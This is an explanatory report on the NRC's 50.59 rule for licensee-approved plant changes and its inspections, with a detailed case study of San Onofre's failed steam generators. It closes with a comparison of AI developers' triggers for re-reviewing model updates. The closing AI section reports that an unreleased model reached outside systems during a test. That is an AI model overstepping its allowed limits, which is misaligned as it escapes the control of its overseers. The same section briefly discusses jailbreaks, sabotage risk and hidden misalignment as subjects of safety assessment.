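Regional inspectors are mainly responsible for checking screenings and evaluations. In January 2008, the NRC combined its 50.59 inspection with part of its plant modification inspection, under procedure 71111.17, and held the combined inspection at each site every three years. It renumbered the procedure as 71111.17T in 2013.

The NRC's inspection procedure *Evaluations of Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2016), the last version in the revision history, gives engineering specialists 86 to 106 hours to review 18 to 37 items. It suggests that 6 to 12 of these be evaluations and the other 12 to 25 be screenings or decisions that 50.59 did not apply. Inspectors choose the items for their safety significance, risk and complexity, after consulting the project manager and the inspectors stationed at the plant. The licensee supplies a list of changes, but the titles may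 not show how complicated each change was, so the procedure advises inspectors to request documents for more changes than they will review and then narrow the selection.

For a site with one reactor, the Inspector General's averages imply about 15 evaluations and 1,425 screenings in three years. Inspectors would then read between 40 and 80 percent of the evaluations but fewer than one in 50 screenings, even though almost every change leaves the process at the screening step.

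The NRC's inspection manual calls such a selection a "smart" sample, as opposed to a random one. Suppose, for illustration, that one screening in 500 is seriously wrong, so that the site makes about three such mistakes in three years. Inspectors who picked 25 screenings at random would have only about a 5 percent chance of picking any of the three, and would spend most of their time on trivial changes. An experienced engineer who looks for complicated changes to important equipment should do considerably better.

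### How the NRC grades a violation

The NRC grades failings at reactors on two scales. The first uses colors to show how much a failing added to the risk at the plant. Green means very low safety significance, White means low to moderate, and Yellow and Red mean greater significance, with Red the highest. The second scale has four severity levels, from I (most serious) to IV.

Colors are a poor fit for breaches of 50.59 because a breach may add no risk. A licensee might skip a required license amendment for a change that turns out to be sound, but the NRC has still lost its chance to review the change beforehand, and the public has lost its chance to request a hearing. The agency therefore treats breaches of the rule as violations that can impede its regulatory work and assigns them a severity level. It does the same when a licensee fails to submit a required report or gives the agency inaccurate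 information.

The severity level still depends largely on how much risk the breach created. The breach at Shearon Harris was only Level IV because the unapproved circuit boards still worked. A Level IV violation normally brings no fine if the licensee corrects the problem. Treating the breach as an obstruction lets the NRC record a violation even when the plant is no less safe, but it does not make the penalty severe. Fines are more likely when failures are serious or widespread, as at Millstone.

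Violations less serious than Level IV are classed as minor. After the failure at San Onofre, inspectors found that the licensee had given the wrong justification for switching from one computer code to another. They rated this violation minor because they saw no reasonable likelihood that the switch would ever have needed NRC approval.

### What the violation counts can and cannot tell

The NRC's *Inspection Procedure Assessment Summary and Outline of Proposed Changes* (2019) gives five years of results for procedure 71111.17T. In these results, a finding is a failing that inspectors considered significant enough to document.

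| | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items reviewed | 797 | 658 | 680 | 780 | 461 |
| Findings | 22 | 11 | 29 | 26 | 6 |
| Findings per 100 items | 2.8 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Hours per item | 6.1 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 4.4 |

Inspectors made 94 findings on 3,376 items, or 2.8 per 100. None was above Green or Severity Level IV. Some findings before 2017 concerned the engineering of plant modifications, which the procedure then also covered, so the number of 50.59 breaches was probably lower than 94.

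The 2.8 percent would mean nearly 1,400 faulty decisions a year if it held for all of the roughly 49,000 screenings and evaluations that licensees complete, but nobody knows whether that estimate is too high or too low. It could be far too high because the inspectors deliberately chose difficult changes, where mistakes are presumably more common. But inspectors also miss things, which would make it too low. In 2009 a team at San Onofre reviewed 35 items, including the steam generator replacement, and did not notice weaknesses that NRC specialists found after the plant had failed.

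The sample is large enough for a national estimate, but inspectors do not choose the items at random. If the NRC drew 700 items a year at random and found mistakes in 3 percent of them, the true rate of detectable mistakes would probably lie between 2 and 4.5 percent. Adding a modest random sample to the "smart" one would let the agency estimate the rate, though inspectors would spend some hours on routine changes. It would not help much with individual plants, since finding no mistakes in 25 random items would still be consistent with an error rate of about 11 percent.

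The results also depend on which regional office inspects. In 2013, inspectors in Region III, which covers the Midwest, made findings on 5.8 percent of items, against 0.3 percent in Region I, in the Northeast. Inspection time does not explain the whole gap, because in 2016 both offices spent about five and a half hours on each item and their rates were still 4.6 and 0.7 percent. Licensees in the Midwest may have made more mistakes, but the offices probably also disagreed about what was worth documenting. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) describes a similar disparity in Green findings of all kinds, which peaked in 2013. The NRC responded with training and guidance to make inspectors apply the threshold for documenting findings more consistently.

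The rate dropped in 2017, after the NRC moved plant modifications to another procedure and cut this inspection from two weeks to one. It made these changes in December 2016 despite a formal objection from within its staff. The narrower scope may account for part of the drop, but representatives of Regions III and IV blamed the lack of time. Region II, in the Southeast, spent the most time on each item that year and was the only region whose rate stayed near its 2016 level. This fits their explanation, although some of Region II's extra time may have gone to documenting violations.

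Less than two years before the cut, Dapas and colleagues reported that the NRC saw no need for more inspection hours on 50.59, because better training would make the existing hours more effective. Anyone who looked only at the number of findings in 2017 might have concluded that the training had also improved licensees' compliance.

### Less inspection from 2026

The inspection is part of the Reactor Oversight Process, the NRC's program since 2000 for inspecting and assessing operating reactors. A 2024 law, the ADVANCE Act, directed the agency to make its oversight more efficient, and the executive order of May 2025 told it to reduce unnecessary burdens. The 50.59 inspection has shrunk in stages:

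| Procedure | How often | 50.59 items per site | Hours per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71111.17T, from January 2017 | Every 3 years | 18 to 37 | 86 to 106 |
| 71111.21M, version of July 2025 | Every 4 years | 7 to 19 | About 420, shared with other engineering topics |
| 71111.21T, from July 2026 | Every 3 years | No minimum | 175 to 210, shared with other engineering topics |

The middle row comes from the NRC's *Comprehensive Engineering Team Inspection (CETI)*, a broad inspection of equipment and design changes. In July 2025 the NRC also told inspectors to aim for the minimum number of items in each procedure, instead of the average number it had previously expected. For 50.59, the minimum was seven items in four years.

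Under its replacement, the NRC's *Engineering Safety Performance Inspection* (2026), two or three inspectors visit a site for up to two weeks. A manager in the regional office chooses the topics from a list of older procedures, including 71111.17T. One option is to review 50.59 screenings or evaluations, at an estimated five hours each. Of the procedure's five sample plans, three include a single 50.59 item and two include none, so inspectors can now complete the inspection without reviewing any 50.59 records. A manager who was worried about a plant's screenings could devote all 175 inspection hours to them, enough for 35 items. The procedure also encourages inspectors to pick topics that nobody has reviewed recently at the site.

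NRC staff had proposed holding this inspection every year, but in March the commissioners decided to hold it every three years (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). That reduced the effort from 175 hours a year per site to about 58 (Obadina and Siwy, *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*).

King, the NRC's executive director for operations, defended a 38 percent cut in inspection hours across the whole program by citing the industry's record. The yearly number of events that brought a plant measurably closer to an accident had fallen by about 60 percent in 25 years. Since 2020, reactors had shut down suddenly about half as often as in the program's first five years. Since 2015, the average yearly number of findings above Green had been about 70 percent lower than before. King gave less weight to Green findings because their number had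 depended on how inspectors interpreted the threshold.

This is good evidence that plants have become safer, and it avoids the circular argument that fewer findings justify fewer inspections. It is weaker evidence about 50.59, because a mistaken screening may cause no event for years, particularly if it concerns equipment that operates only in an accident. The violation at Shearon Harris, for example, would not have appeared in any of King's figures.

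The timing is also awkward, since the rule the NRC proposed in July 2026 would let licensees approve more changes themselves. The commissioners seem aware of the problem. They asked for a review of the new engineering inspection in mid-2028, 24 months after it starts, and for an assessment of how all the changes to rules and oversight work together. They left room to increase inspections again if safety performance declines significantly. They also approved a new threshold for documenting minor issues, so counts of low-level findings after 2026 may not be comparable with earlier ones.

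### Other ways an error comes to light

The NRC stations at least two resident inspectors at every operating plant, and the 2026 changes keep them there. They see the equipment daily and can notice when it doesn't match its description, but they are less likely to find a calculation error. *Plant Modifications*, an NRC inspection procedure, required inspectors, normally the residents, to check at least two modifications per site each year. The 2026 changes eliminate that procedure and divide its contents among other procedures, including the one for the new engineering inspection.

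Employees often know more than any inspector, as the engineer at Millstone did, but their knowledge helps only if they report what they find and managers act on it. The NRC sends a separate team to check how a licensee handles the problems its staff identify. The commissioners kept this inspection but cut the team from four members to two, set the interval at three years, and narrowed the scope to the licensee's corrective action program. Obadina and Siwy instead list obstacles to the free flow of information as a topic for yearly follow-up reviews. These obstacles presumably include employees' fear of speaking up.

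Sometimes the equipment fails first, as it did at San Onofre. The NRC calls the resulting findings "self-revealed".

Members of the public can petition the NRC under 10 CFR 2.206 to act on a possible safety problem, but they are at a disadvantage when a licensee uses 50.59. The NRC announces an application for a license amendment and lets people request a hearing before it decides, but a change the licensee approves itself comes with no such notice. In June 2012, after the steam generators at San Onofre had failed, the environmental group Friends of the Earth asked the NRC to require a license amendment for them. The commissioners referred the request to the 2.206 petition process in November. In March 2014, nine months after the licensee had announced that the plant would close permanently, the NRC extended its deadline for a proposed decision to August.

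## San Onofre, where new steam generators failed after self-approval

Southern California Edison, the licensee, decided under 50.59 that San Onofre's new steam generators needed no license amendment, and NRC inspectors read its paperwork and found nothing wrong. One generator leaked after 11 months of operation, and Edison never ran either of the plant's reactors again.

### What Edison replaced

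San Onofre's Units 2 and 3 each had two steam generators. Inside each generator, water heated by the reactor flows through thousands of thin metal tubes bent into an upside-down U. Cooler water outside the tubes boils, and the steam drives the turbine. The reactor's water is radioactive and at much higher pressure, so a hole in a tube lets radioactive water into the steam, which leaves the containment building.

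The original generators had been in service since the early 1980s, and Edison expected them to wear out before its licenses expired in 2022. In 2004 it hired Mitsubishi Heavy Industries to build four new ones, and it expected the project to cost about $680 million. The NRC Office of the Inspector General lists the main changes. Each new generator had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350 and weighed 643.6 tons, 23.6 more than the old one, though its height and upper diameter were the same. Edison also changed the tube alloy, the material of the tube supports, and the design of the anti-vibration bars, which steady the curved tops of the tubes.

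Edison told the NRC in June 2006 that it would replace the steam generators under 50.59. It seems to have planned the project around that choice. Fairewinds' *San Onofre Steam Generator Failures Could Have Been Prevented*, a critique of the project, quotes a trade article that called avoiding prior approval "the major premise" of the replacement. Friends of the Earth told the NRC that Edison's specifications required the supplier to justify a replacement without NRC approval.

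Dean (2015), in *Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206*, replied for the NRC that designing a change to fit within 50.59 breaks no rule and raises no safety concern. The industry guide suggests redesigning a change that would otherwise need approval, which is reasonable if the redesign makes the change smaller. But Dean relied on a passage in the NRC's 2015 review of the case, by Dapas and colleagues, which states that a change that meets the criteria "demonstrates the continued adequate protection" of the public. The same review also states that 50.59 is not the final determination of safety. The failures at San Onofre support this second statement and are hard to reconcile with the first.

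Critics also objected to some press and industry accounts that had called the new generators "like-for-like" replacements, and Dapas and colleagues agreed that they were not. In the industry, the phrase means an identical part, which a licensee can install as maintenance without applying 50.59. Edison had not claimed that exemption, and it wrote both a screening and an evaluation.

### Edison's decision that it needed no amendment

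Edison's screening found three adverse changes, all to calculation methods. Edison had used a different computer program to calculate stresses in the generators, a different method for the effects of earthquakes on the inside of the reactor vessel, and different calculations for how thin a tube wall could safely become. In the evaluation that followed, Edison answered "N/A" to the first seven criteria. Under criterion (viii), on methods, it concluded that none of the three changes required a license amendment.

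So Edison never evaluated the extra tubes and the new supports against the criteria on accidents and malfunctions. It had screened them out as harmless or beneficial. Its screening described the new materials as "a vast improvement" in resistance to corrosion and wear.

The NRC reviewed part of the project in advance. The new generators required changes to the technical specifications for inspecting and repairing tubes and for the peak pressure in the containment building after an accident. Edison applied for these changes in June 2008, and the NRC approved them a year later, but the application did not address whether the tubes would vibrate.

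Edison installed Unit 2's generators between September 2009 and April 2010, and Unit 3's between October 2010 and February 2011.

### The leak

On the afternoon of January 31, 2012, an alarm in Unit 3's control room indicated that radioactive water was leaking into the steam. According to the NRC's follow-up inspection report, *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* (2012), operators began their leak procedure at 3:05 p.m., started reducing power at about 4:30, and shut down the reactor by hand at 5:31. They estimated the leak at 75 gallons a day, half of what the license allowed during steady operation, but it had been growing quickly.

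Edison calculated that the release exposed a member of the public to at most about 0.00005 millirem, against a yearly limit of 100. The tube damage was more serious. More than 100 tubes in Unit 3 had worn significantly by rubbing against each other, and eight failed pressure tests, which meant they could have burst in some accidents. A loss of pressure on the steam side, for example, would have put extra strain on all the weakened tubes at once.

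Unit 2 was already shut down for refueling. Workers found wear where its tubes touched the retainer bars, which are part of the vibration supports. They later found two tubes that had rubbed against each other, as in Unit 3. Edison had to plug six tubes and plugged another 186 as a precaution.

In March 2012 the NRC confirmed in a letter that Edison would not restart either unit until the agency was satisfied. In October Edison proposed running Unit 2 at no more than 70 percent power for up to 150 days before inspecting the tubes again. In May 2013 an NRC licensing board ruled that the agency's restart review amounted to a license amendment, which would have given the public a right to request a hearing. On June 7 Edison announced that it would close both units permanently. It gave no reason in its letter to the NRC. The commissioners later vacated the board's ruling because the closure had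 made it moot.

### Why the tubes vibrated

Water and steam rushing past a tube push it slightly, and the tube springs back. At low speeds the movement dies away. Above a critical speed, the flow adds energy to each swing faster than friction and the surrounding liquid can remove it, so the swings grow until the tube hits its neighbor. Engineers call this fluid-elastic instability. They check for it with a stability ratio:

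stability ratio = speed of the flow ÷ critical speed

A tube is stable if the ratio is below 1. The critical speed is lower where the mixture contains more steam, because there is less liquid to damp the movement.

Mitsubishi used one computer code, FIT-III, to predict the flow, and fed the results into a second code that predicted vibration. FIT-III underestimated both the flow speed and the amount of steam, and both errors made the tubes look more stable than they were. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the predicted flow speed is 6 meters per second and the predicted critical speed, above which a tube becomes unstable, is 10. The ratio of flow speed to critical speed is 0.6, which looks safe. If the real flow speed is 9 and the extra steam lowers the critical speed to 8, the ratio is about 1.1, and the tube will shake against the next one.

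Anti-vibration bars sit between the tubes and stop them from moving sideways. At San Onofre the curved sections moved in the plane of the U, parallel to the bars, where little except friction held them. Mitsubishi concluded that its bars had not pressed on the tubes hard enough. Designers in the United States and Japan had assumed that bars that controlled sideways movement would also control movement in the plane of the U. According to Dapas and colleagues, no steam generator anywhere was known to have failed in this way before.

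In July 2012, the NRC announced that faulty computer modeling and manufacturing issues had contributed to the wear (NRC, 2012). The follow-up team then examined several problems with Unit 3's manufacture and delivery, including a cracked weld that Mitsubishi had repaired and a jolt recorded during shipping. It accepted analyses showing that the jolt had not damaged the tubes and that the weld and its repair were very unlikely to have caused the wear. In a separate inspection, NRC inspectors found that Mitsubishi had poorly controlled the handover between the section that designed the steam generators and the research center involved in the flow and vibration analyses.

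Edison was responsible for checking Mitsubishi's work. The NRC closed its last two questions about the cause in *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* (2013). That December, it issued the design control violation against Edison, rating it White for Unit 3 and Green for Unit 2, which had not leaked.

### How the error passed the test

Edison did not evaluate the tubes under criterion (ii), which covers changes that make a malfunction more likely, but it would probably have reached the same answer if it had. The engineers would have consulted the vibration analysis, seen a comfortable margin and written that a malfunction was no more likely than before. The former head of the NRC's regional office told the Inspector General that if a licensee's design inputs "say the right things, it will pass 50.59."

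Criterion (viii) covers changes to calculation methods, but only methods described in the safety analysis report. San Onofre's report did not describe how engineers had modeled the flow in the original generators. After the leak, an NRC inspector concluded that Edison could not have departed from a method that the report did not contain. Dapas and colleagues found that the report gave few details of the generators' design, because manufacturers treat their design criteria as trade secrets. As a result, Edison had to justify changing its stress program, which had nothing to do with the failure, but did not have to justify using the faulty flow code.

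The officials interviewed disagreed about how much Edison could have known. A former deputy head of the regional office believed Edison had seen that some of the flow and stability figures looked wrong and had accepted them as a matter of engineering judgment. An NRC branch chief who oversaw San Onofre said all the signs were that Edison had not known about the error in the code. NRC investigators looked into but did not substantiate a related allegation that an Edison employee had deliberately given inspectors incomplete information about the replacement.

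The leader of the NRC team sent to San Onofre after the leak took a position between these two. He said the team did not think Edison had the correct speeds available during the 50.59 process, but that Edison might have found the problem if it had checked some of the information more thoroughly. That check belonged to design control, which comes before 50.59. The error was already in the documents Edison's staff used to fill in the screening form.

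### The 2009 inspection

Three inspectors visited San Onofre from August 24 to September 4, 2009. They reviewed 15 screenings, 12 plant modifications and eight evaluations, one of which was the package for Unit 2's steam generators. They reported no significant findings.

The team was inexperienced. Its leader and another member had become fully qualified inspectors about 14 months earlier, and the third was still in training. The inspector assigned to the steam generators had joined the NRC from college and was on roughly his second 50.59 inspection. He remembered spending two or three days on the package. He said he usually searched the safety analysis report for the words "steam generator" and compared what he found with the licensee's list.

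An NRC report of March 2010 on the replacement project also recorded no significant findings on design, based partly on this inspection. Inspectors did not select Unit 3's 50.59 package for review in the later inspections of that unit.

### What experts found later

The Inspector General's staff compared the package with the safety analysis report and found at least 14 changed calculation methods that Edison's screening had not mentioned, all in a section on mechanical systems and components. A senior NRC inspector who read the same section thought Edison should have screened and evaluated at least 15 of the 41 computer codes listed there.

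Two NRC branch chiefs with expertise in 50.59 also reviewed the package for the inquiry. They objected that it made unsupported general claims of improvement and rarely stated the plant's design requirements. They also found that Edison had redone some analyses to show that the new equipment met its requirements, a step that should have led to an evaluation under the industry guide.

One of them said that if he had seen the package in 2009, he would have told Edison that its documentation was inadequate. But he could not tell from the package whether the replacement had needed a license amendment. In August 2014, the NRC's reactor office likewise told the Inspector General that it lacked the information to decide whether the 14 changes belonged in the screening. Some might have screened out legitimately, and the rule does not require licensees to keep screening records.

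These criticisms are persuasive about the paperwork, but none of the experts identified the flow code as the problem from reading the package. A better inspector in 2009 might have made Edison rewrite its evaluation, but the generators would probably still have leaked. The same branch chief would have expected Edison to supply the missing documents, possibly before installation, but not necessarily to change the design.

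Inexperience does not fully explain the missed items either. In 2012 the manager of the NRC's 50.59 program reviewed the package and found two problems with its methods, but he also overlooked the 14 changes. He had checked that the changes in Edison's evaluation appeared in the safety analysis report, but had not checked the report for changes missing from the evaluation.

### "Similar" and "intended"

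One of the two problems he found was Edison's switch from a stress analysis program called ANSYS to another called ABAQUS. Edison treated the switch as a revision to part of its existing method. It ran test cases through both programs, got results within 1 percent of each other, and concluded that it needed no license amendment. The program manager considered ABAQUS a different method. If it was, matching results were not enough, and Edison could avoid an amendment only if the NRC had already approved ABAQUS for the "intended application".

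The follow-up team agreed that ABAQUS was a different method, but decided that Edison had not needed an amendment because the NRC had approved it at other plants "in similar applications". The team cited five research reports and the safety analysis report of Comanche Peak, a plant in Texas that had used ABAQUS to predict how pipes would move after a rupture.

The Inspector General objected that the rule does not use the word "similar". The acting director of the NRC's reactor office said the research reports did not amount to approval. The engineer who had closed the question said he had looked for similar uses, not for NRC approval of this one, and that his inspection plan was "probably flawed". The regional office still defended the result in 2014, arguing that the NRC had approved the use of ABAQUS when it licensed Comanche Peak.

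The team's conclusion made sense as engineering, because both programs are widely used and solve the same kind of problem, and the test results agreed. But letting a licensee rely on technical similarity would let it decide for itself what the NRC would have approved, which criterion (viii) exists to prevent.

The team recorded only a minor violation, for Edison's failure to address whether the NRC had approved ABAQUS. It rated the violation minor on the assumption that the switch would never have needed approval, which depended on the team's disputed reading of "similar". The acting director, however, thought Edison had been right to call the switch a revision of its existing method. Dapas and colleagues sided with the follow-up team and promised a notice to licensees setting out the NRC's position.

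### Whether the replacement needed an amendment

The larger question was whether Edison should have applied for an amendment for the steam generators as a whole. The Inspector General found that the NRC's inspectors had never answered it in writing, and that the officials it interviewed disagreed:

| Official | Did Edison need an amendment? | Would a review have caught the flaw? |
|---|---|---|
| Former deputy regional administrator | Yes, in hindsight | Yes, the NRC would have rejected the design |
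| Former regional administrator | No direct answer, but the design was "basically unlicensable" | Reviewers would have asked the right kind of questions |
| His successor's deputy, in office in 2014 | Not for the items inspected | Probably not |
| Acting director of the reactor office | Impossible to say | Probably not |
| Deputy executive director | No direct answer | Possibly |

The former deputy regional administrator argued that Edison had violated the rule under criterion (ii), because the flow conditions and the weak support at the top of the tubes had more than minimally increased the likelihood of a malfunction. Some of his colleagues agreed but wanted to excuse Edison because it could not have known about the increased risk when it made the decision.

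This disagreement exposes a gap in the rule, which requires an amendment if a change "would" cause a more than minimal increase but doesn't specify whether that means in fact or according to the licensee's analysis. Under the first reading, a licensee with a hidden design flaw has broken the rule without knowing it, and nobody can be sure that a change complied until the equipment has run for years. Under the second, a licensee whose analysis misses the increase doesn't need an amendment. The NRC's enforcement came closer to the second reading, since it penalized Edison for failing to check the design and not for failing to ask permission.

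The former deputy said that the regional office did not pursue the alleged violation because an investigation was open and a Friends of the Earth petition raised the same question. The office expected the board reviewing the petition to answer it. In July 2015 Dean dismissed the petition as moot because the plant would never run again and so did not need a license amendment.

When the group complained that this left the question open, Dean cited the statement by Dapas and colleagues that inspectors had found Edison's conclusion consistent with the rule. The inspections can't fully support that statement, because the inspectors had looked at a sample and the reactor office had admitted seven months earlier that it could not account for the 14 missing changes. Dapas ran the regional office and Dean ran the reactor office, so they were also judging their own staff's work. The evidence best supports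 the acting director's answer that nobody can say.

### Whether a full review would have caught the flaw

The former regional administrator gave the most specific reason to think that NRC review would have helped. Edison's design accepted a mixture of up to 95 percent steam by volume around the tubes, and no other plant went above 90. He said an NRC reviewer would have noticed the difference and asked about it. The designers had set this limit, so a reviewer could have questioned it without knowing that FIT-III was wrong. Dapas and colleagues also concluded, from limited data, that conditions in the generators were outside the range in which other replacements had worked.

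There is also some evidence that the NRC had the skills to find the problem. After the leak, a member of its team ran an independent model of the flow and got results inconsistent with Edison's.

However, the deputy regional administrator in office in 2014 pointed out that reviewers do not usually rerun a licensee's model. If the licensee explains the model and reports an acceptable result, the NRC may accept that result. NRC review guidance at the time was vague about tube vibration, and the industry's design standards did not properly address movement in the plane of the U. A reviewer who followed both could have approved the design.

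What the NRC examined would also have depended on the scope of the application. If Edison had applied for an amendment because of its switch to ABAQUS, the NRC would have assigned specialists in stress analysis, who would have had no particular reason to examine the flow. The 2009 amendments show how narrow a review can be. The NRC spent a year on an application connected with these steam generators and did not discover that the tubes would shake.

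The former deputy's certainty that the NRC would have rejected the design therefore looks like hindsight, since by the time he spoke, the agency knew how the generators had failed. Reviewers would have had a fair chance of raising the alarm if they had compared the whole design with other plants, but probably not if they had looked only at the item that triggered the amendment.

Several officials replied that this test was wrong for both 50.59 and the 2009 inspection, because neither was meant to find design errors. The former director of the reactor office said that the process would not stop a licensee from buying bad equipment, and that protecting Edison's investment was not the NRC's job. He also considered the event minor for safety, since the plant had shut down as intended. The first NRC team on site, however, had called the loss of tube integrity "a serious safety issue" that Edison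 had to resolve before restarting the reactors.

The reply is correct about the purpose of the inspection but does not fully answer the criticism. Without an amendment review, the only check on the design was Edison's verification of Mitsubishi's calculations, and that check failed. "They screwed it up and we didn't pick it up," the deputy executive director said.

The record of other plants is more reassuring. The former director said that the NRC had not had a problem with the 53 plants that had replaced their steam generators under 50.59. A review of 12 years of 50.59 inspections found 138 problems, none especially important for safety. But only six plants had obtained an amendment first, which is too few to show whether NRC review makes a bad design less likely. If one replacement in 25 failed with or without an amendment, there would still be about a 78 percent chance that all six would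 succeed.

The former regional administrator wanted the NRC to remove some changes from 50.59 and require a license amendment for any major component of the reactor coolant system. The extra work would have been modest for steam generators, at least, because there had been 53 replacements since 1989, or about two a year.

### What the NRC changed

Dapas and colleagues rejected that idea in March 2015, concluding that the rule was adequate for large and complex replacements because its purpose is to preserve the basis of the license, regardless of a component's size. They argued that the failure came from a design error Edison had not recognized, and that no wording of 50.59 would have revealed it. Sigmon's *Continuing to Learn the Lessons of San Onofre* summarized the review for the public as 17 actions to improve tools that were already effective.

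The NRC planned two notices to licensees about their 50.59 paperwork. One would correct the industry guide's misleading sentence on revised methods, which Edison had quoted in its evaluation. The other would remind licensees to address every relevant change to the safety analysis report in their screenings, and would explain that a hand calculation counts as a method. The agency also began workshops on 50.59 for its staff and promised formal training. These measures respond to problems the experts found in Edison's package, but according to the review, those problems had not caused the leak.

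The action that most directly addressed the cause was new guidance for reviewing steam generator designs in two stages. A reviewer would first ask whether a design was equivalent to one that had already worked, or a justified extension of it. If not, the reviewer would examine the calculations in detail. The 50.59 criteria do not include a comparison with other plants, though such a comparison could have shown that the 95 percent figure was unusual.

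The NRC intended its inspectors to use this guidance even when a licensee did not need an amendment. But the guidance would not require a licensee with an unusual design to apply for one. The NRC would also still have to select the replacement for inspection early enough for the findings to make a difference. In 2009 the inspectors finished their visit in the same month that Edison began installing the first new generator.

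## How AI developers decide today whether an update needs new safety review

No AI regulator has written an equivalent of the eight criteria in 10 CFR 50.59. Developers mostly use their own tests to decide whether an update to a released model needs new safety review. Each developer sets out its test in its safety framework, a published policy on the evaluations and safeguards a model needs before release. California and the European Union have added legal triggers for new review. Since June 2026, the US federal government has also intervened in releases by Anthropic and OpenAI under a procedure it has not published.

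### Which updates the public hears about

A developer can change a deployed model in at least five ways, and it tends to announce the ones that customers will notice.

| Kind of update | Example | What developers usually publish |
|---|---|---|
| New base model | A larger model trained from scratch | A launch announcement and a system card, which describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards |
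| Further training | Extra training on programming | A system card or a shorter addendum, if the result gets a new name |
| New instructions | A rewritten system prompt, the standing text a model receives before each conversation | Sometimes the text, rarely a safety document |
| New tools or access | A connection to users' email | A product announcement, sometimes with safety tests |
| Altered safeguards | A retrained filter for questions about weapons | Usually nothing at the time |

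OpenAI documents the safety of its model updates unevenly, as a copy of its safety page kept by ConductAtlas shows. GPT-5.2 appears there as an update to the GPT-5 system card, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming variant with a lower version number, has its own card. OpenAI also published an addendum on how GPT-5 handled sensitive conversations, so a change can get a safety document without a new model name.

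Safeguards probably change most often. In October 2024 Anthropic described plans for classifiers, smaller models that screen what users ask and what the main model answers. According to its log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), staff would regularly retrain these classifiers on newly discovered attacks. If they could not immediately fix a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the safeguards, they could adjust the main model's instructions in the meantime. Announcing every such change would be tedious, and some announcements would help attackers.

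To compare the triggers below, suppose a developer gives a released model two more months of training on programming and, in the same update, connects it to users' email. (The example is invented.)

### Anthropic's trigger before and after February 2026

Anthropic used to have numerical triggers for a new safety review. From October 2024, it had to carry out a comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements made after the main training. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for better methods. For example, using three times as much computation with methods three times as efficient raises effective compute ninefold.

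The first version of the policy, from 2023, set the testing interval at three months. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic lengthened the interval because it led teams to favor frequent tests over thorough ones. Anthropic had also finished one round of tests three days late, and it admitted that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

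The two months of training in the example would have counted toward the six months that trigger a new assessment. After two more updates like it, Anthropic would have had to run one even if nobody thought the model had changed much.

A complete rewrite in February 2026 replaced this trigger. The current version, 3.4, has two parts. It took effect on July 8 and was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its page on December 2.

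The first way is to review on a schedule. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models, plus internal models that could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Each report describes Anthropic's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. A model released just after that date might not appear in a Risk Report until about seven months later, though it would normally have a system card at launch.

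The second part requires a separate analysis between reports in two situations:

- Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analyzed in public. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research.
- Anthropic determines that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has publicly analyzed. It then has 30 days to publish.

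The policy does not define "significantly more capable", so in the example Anthropic would have to test the model and decide whether two months of programming practice had made that much difference. This is more like a screening than the old trigger was, because engineers could read the fourfold figure off their training records. A system card counts as public analysis, so each newly analyzed model can become the standard for the next. If a series of models each improved modestly, none of them might trigger a separate analysis, and only the policy's schedule would require one.

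No trigger specifically covers the email connection. For changes to safeguards, Anthropic commits either to keep its practices consistent with its latest Risk Report or to track notable changes and report them, generally in the next one. It also says it should make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. Anthropic could still loosen a safeguard and tell the public several months later.

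Anthropic had good reasons to rewrite its policy. Under the old one, finding that a model had crossed a capability threshold could commit the company to very expensive safeguards or even a pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that this gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one. That problem concerned what happened after an assessment, so it does not explain why the numbers had to be removed from the assessment schedule.

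Anthropic had also said that capabilities were becoming hard to judge. Two weeks before the rewrite, it concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". In July it revised the threshold again and noted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The trigger for a separate analysis relies on similar judgments.

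Developers also use evidence from past models to assess new ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that hidden and severe misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) is very unlikely in the models it covers. One of its four supporting claims is that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes such misalignment unlikely. The report also lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

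### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve AI. When introducing this version, OpenAI explained that a model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could create unprecedented ones. A model with High capability needs safeguards before release.

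The framework calls for testing in four cases:

1. OpenAI plans to release a frontier model, one of its most capable, to the public.
2. An agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, substantially advances what AI can do. This includes important agents that only OpenAI's staff use.
3. A significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model means that the earlier report on its capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applies. Examples are major new features, letting customers fine-tune the model, and releasing its weights.
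4. An incremental update, or a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one, shows an unexpectedly large increase in capability.

This is the broadest of the company triggers because its third case can apply even when the weights stay the same. In the example, the email connection would need new tests if the old safeguards report was written on the assumption that the model had no access to private messages. The fourth case would cover the extra training only if the gain was unexpected. A developer that expects a large gain from an incremental update could argue that the fourth case does not apply, but it would then find it hard to deny that the update was a new frontier model.

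This wording may change, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework. OpenAI had also paused its largest planned training run of one kind after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test. A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers loss of control, harmful manipulation, incident reporting and who at the company is responsible for managing risk.

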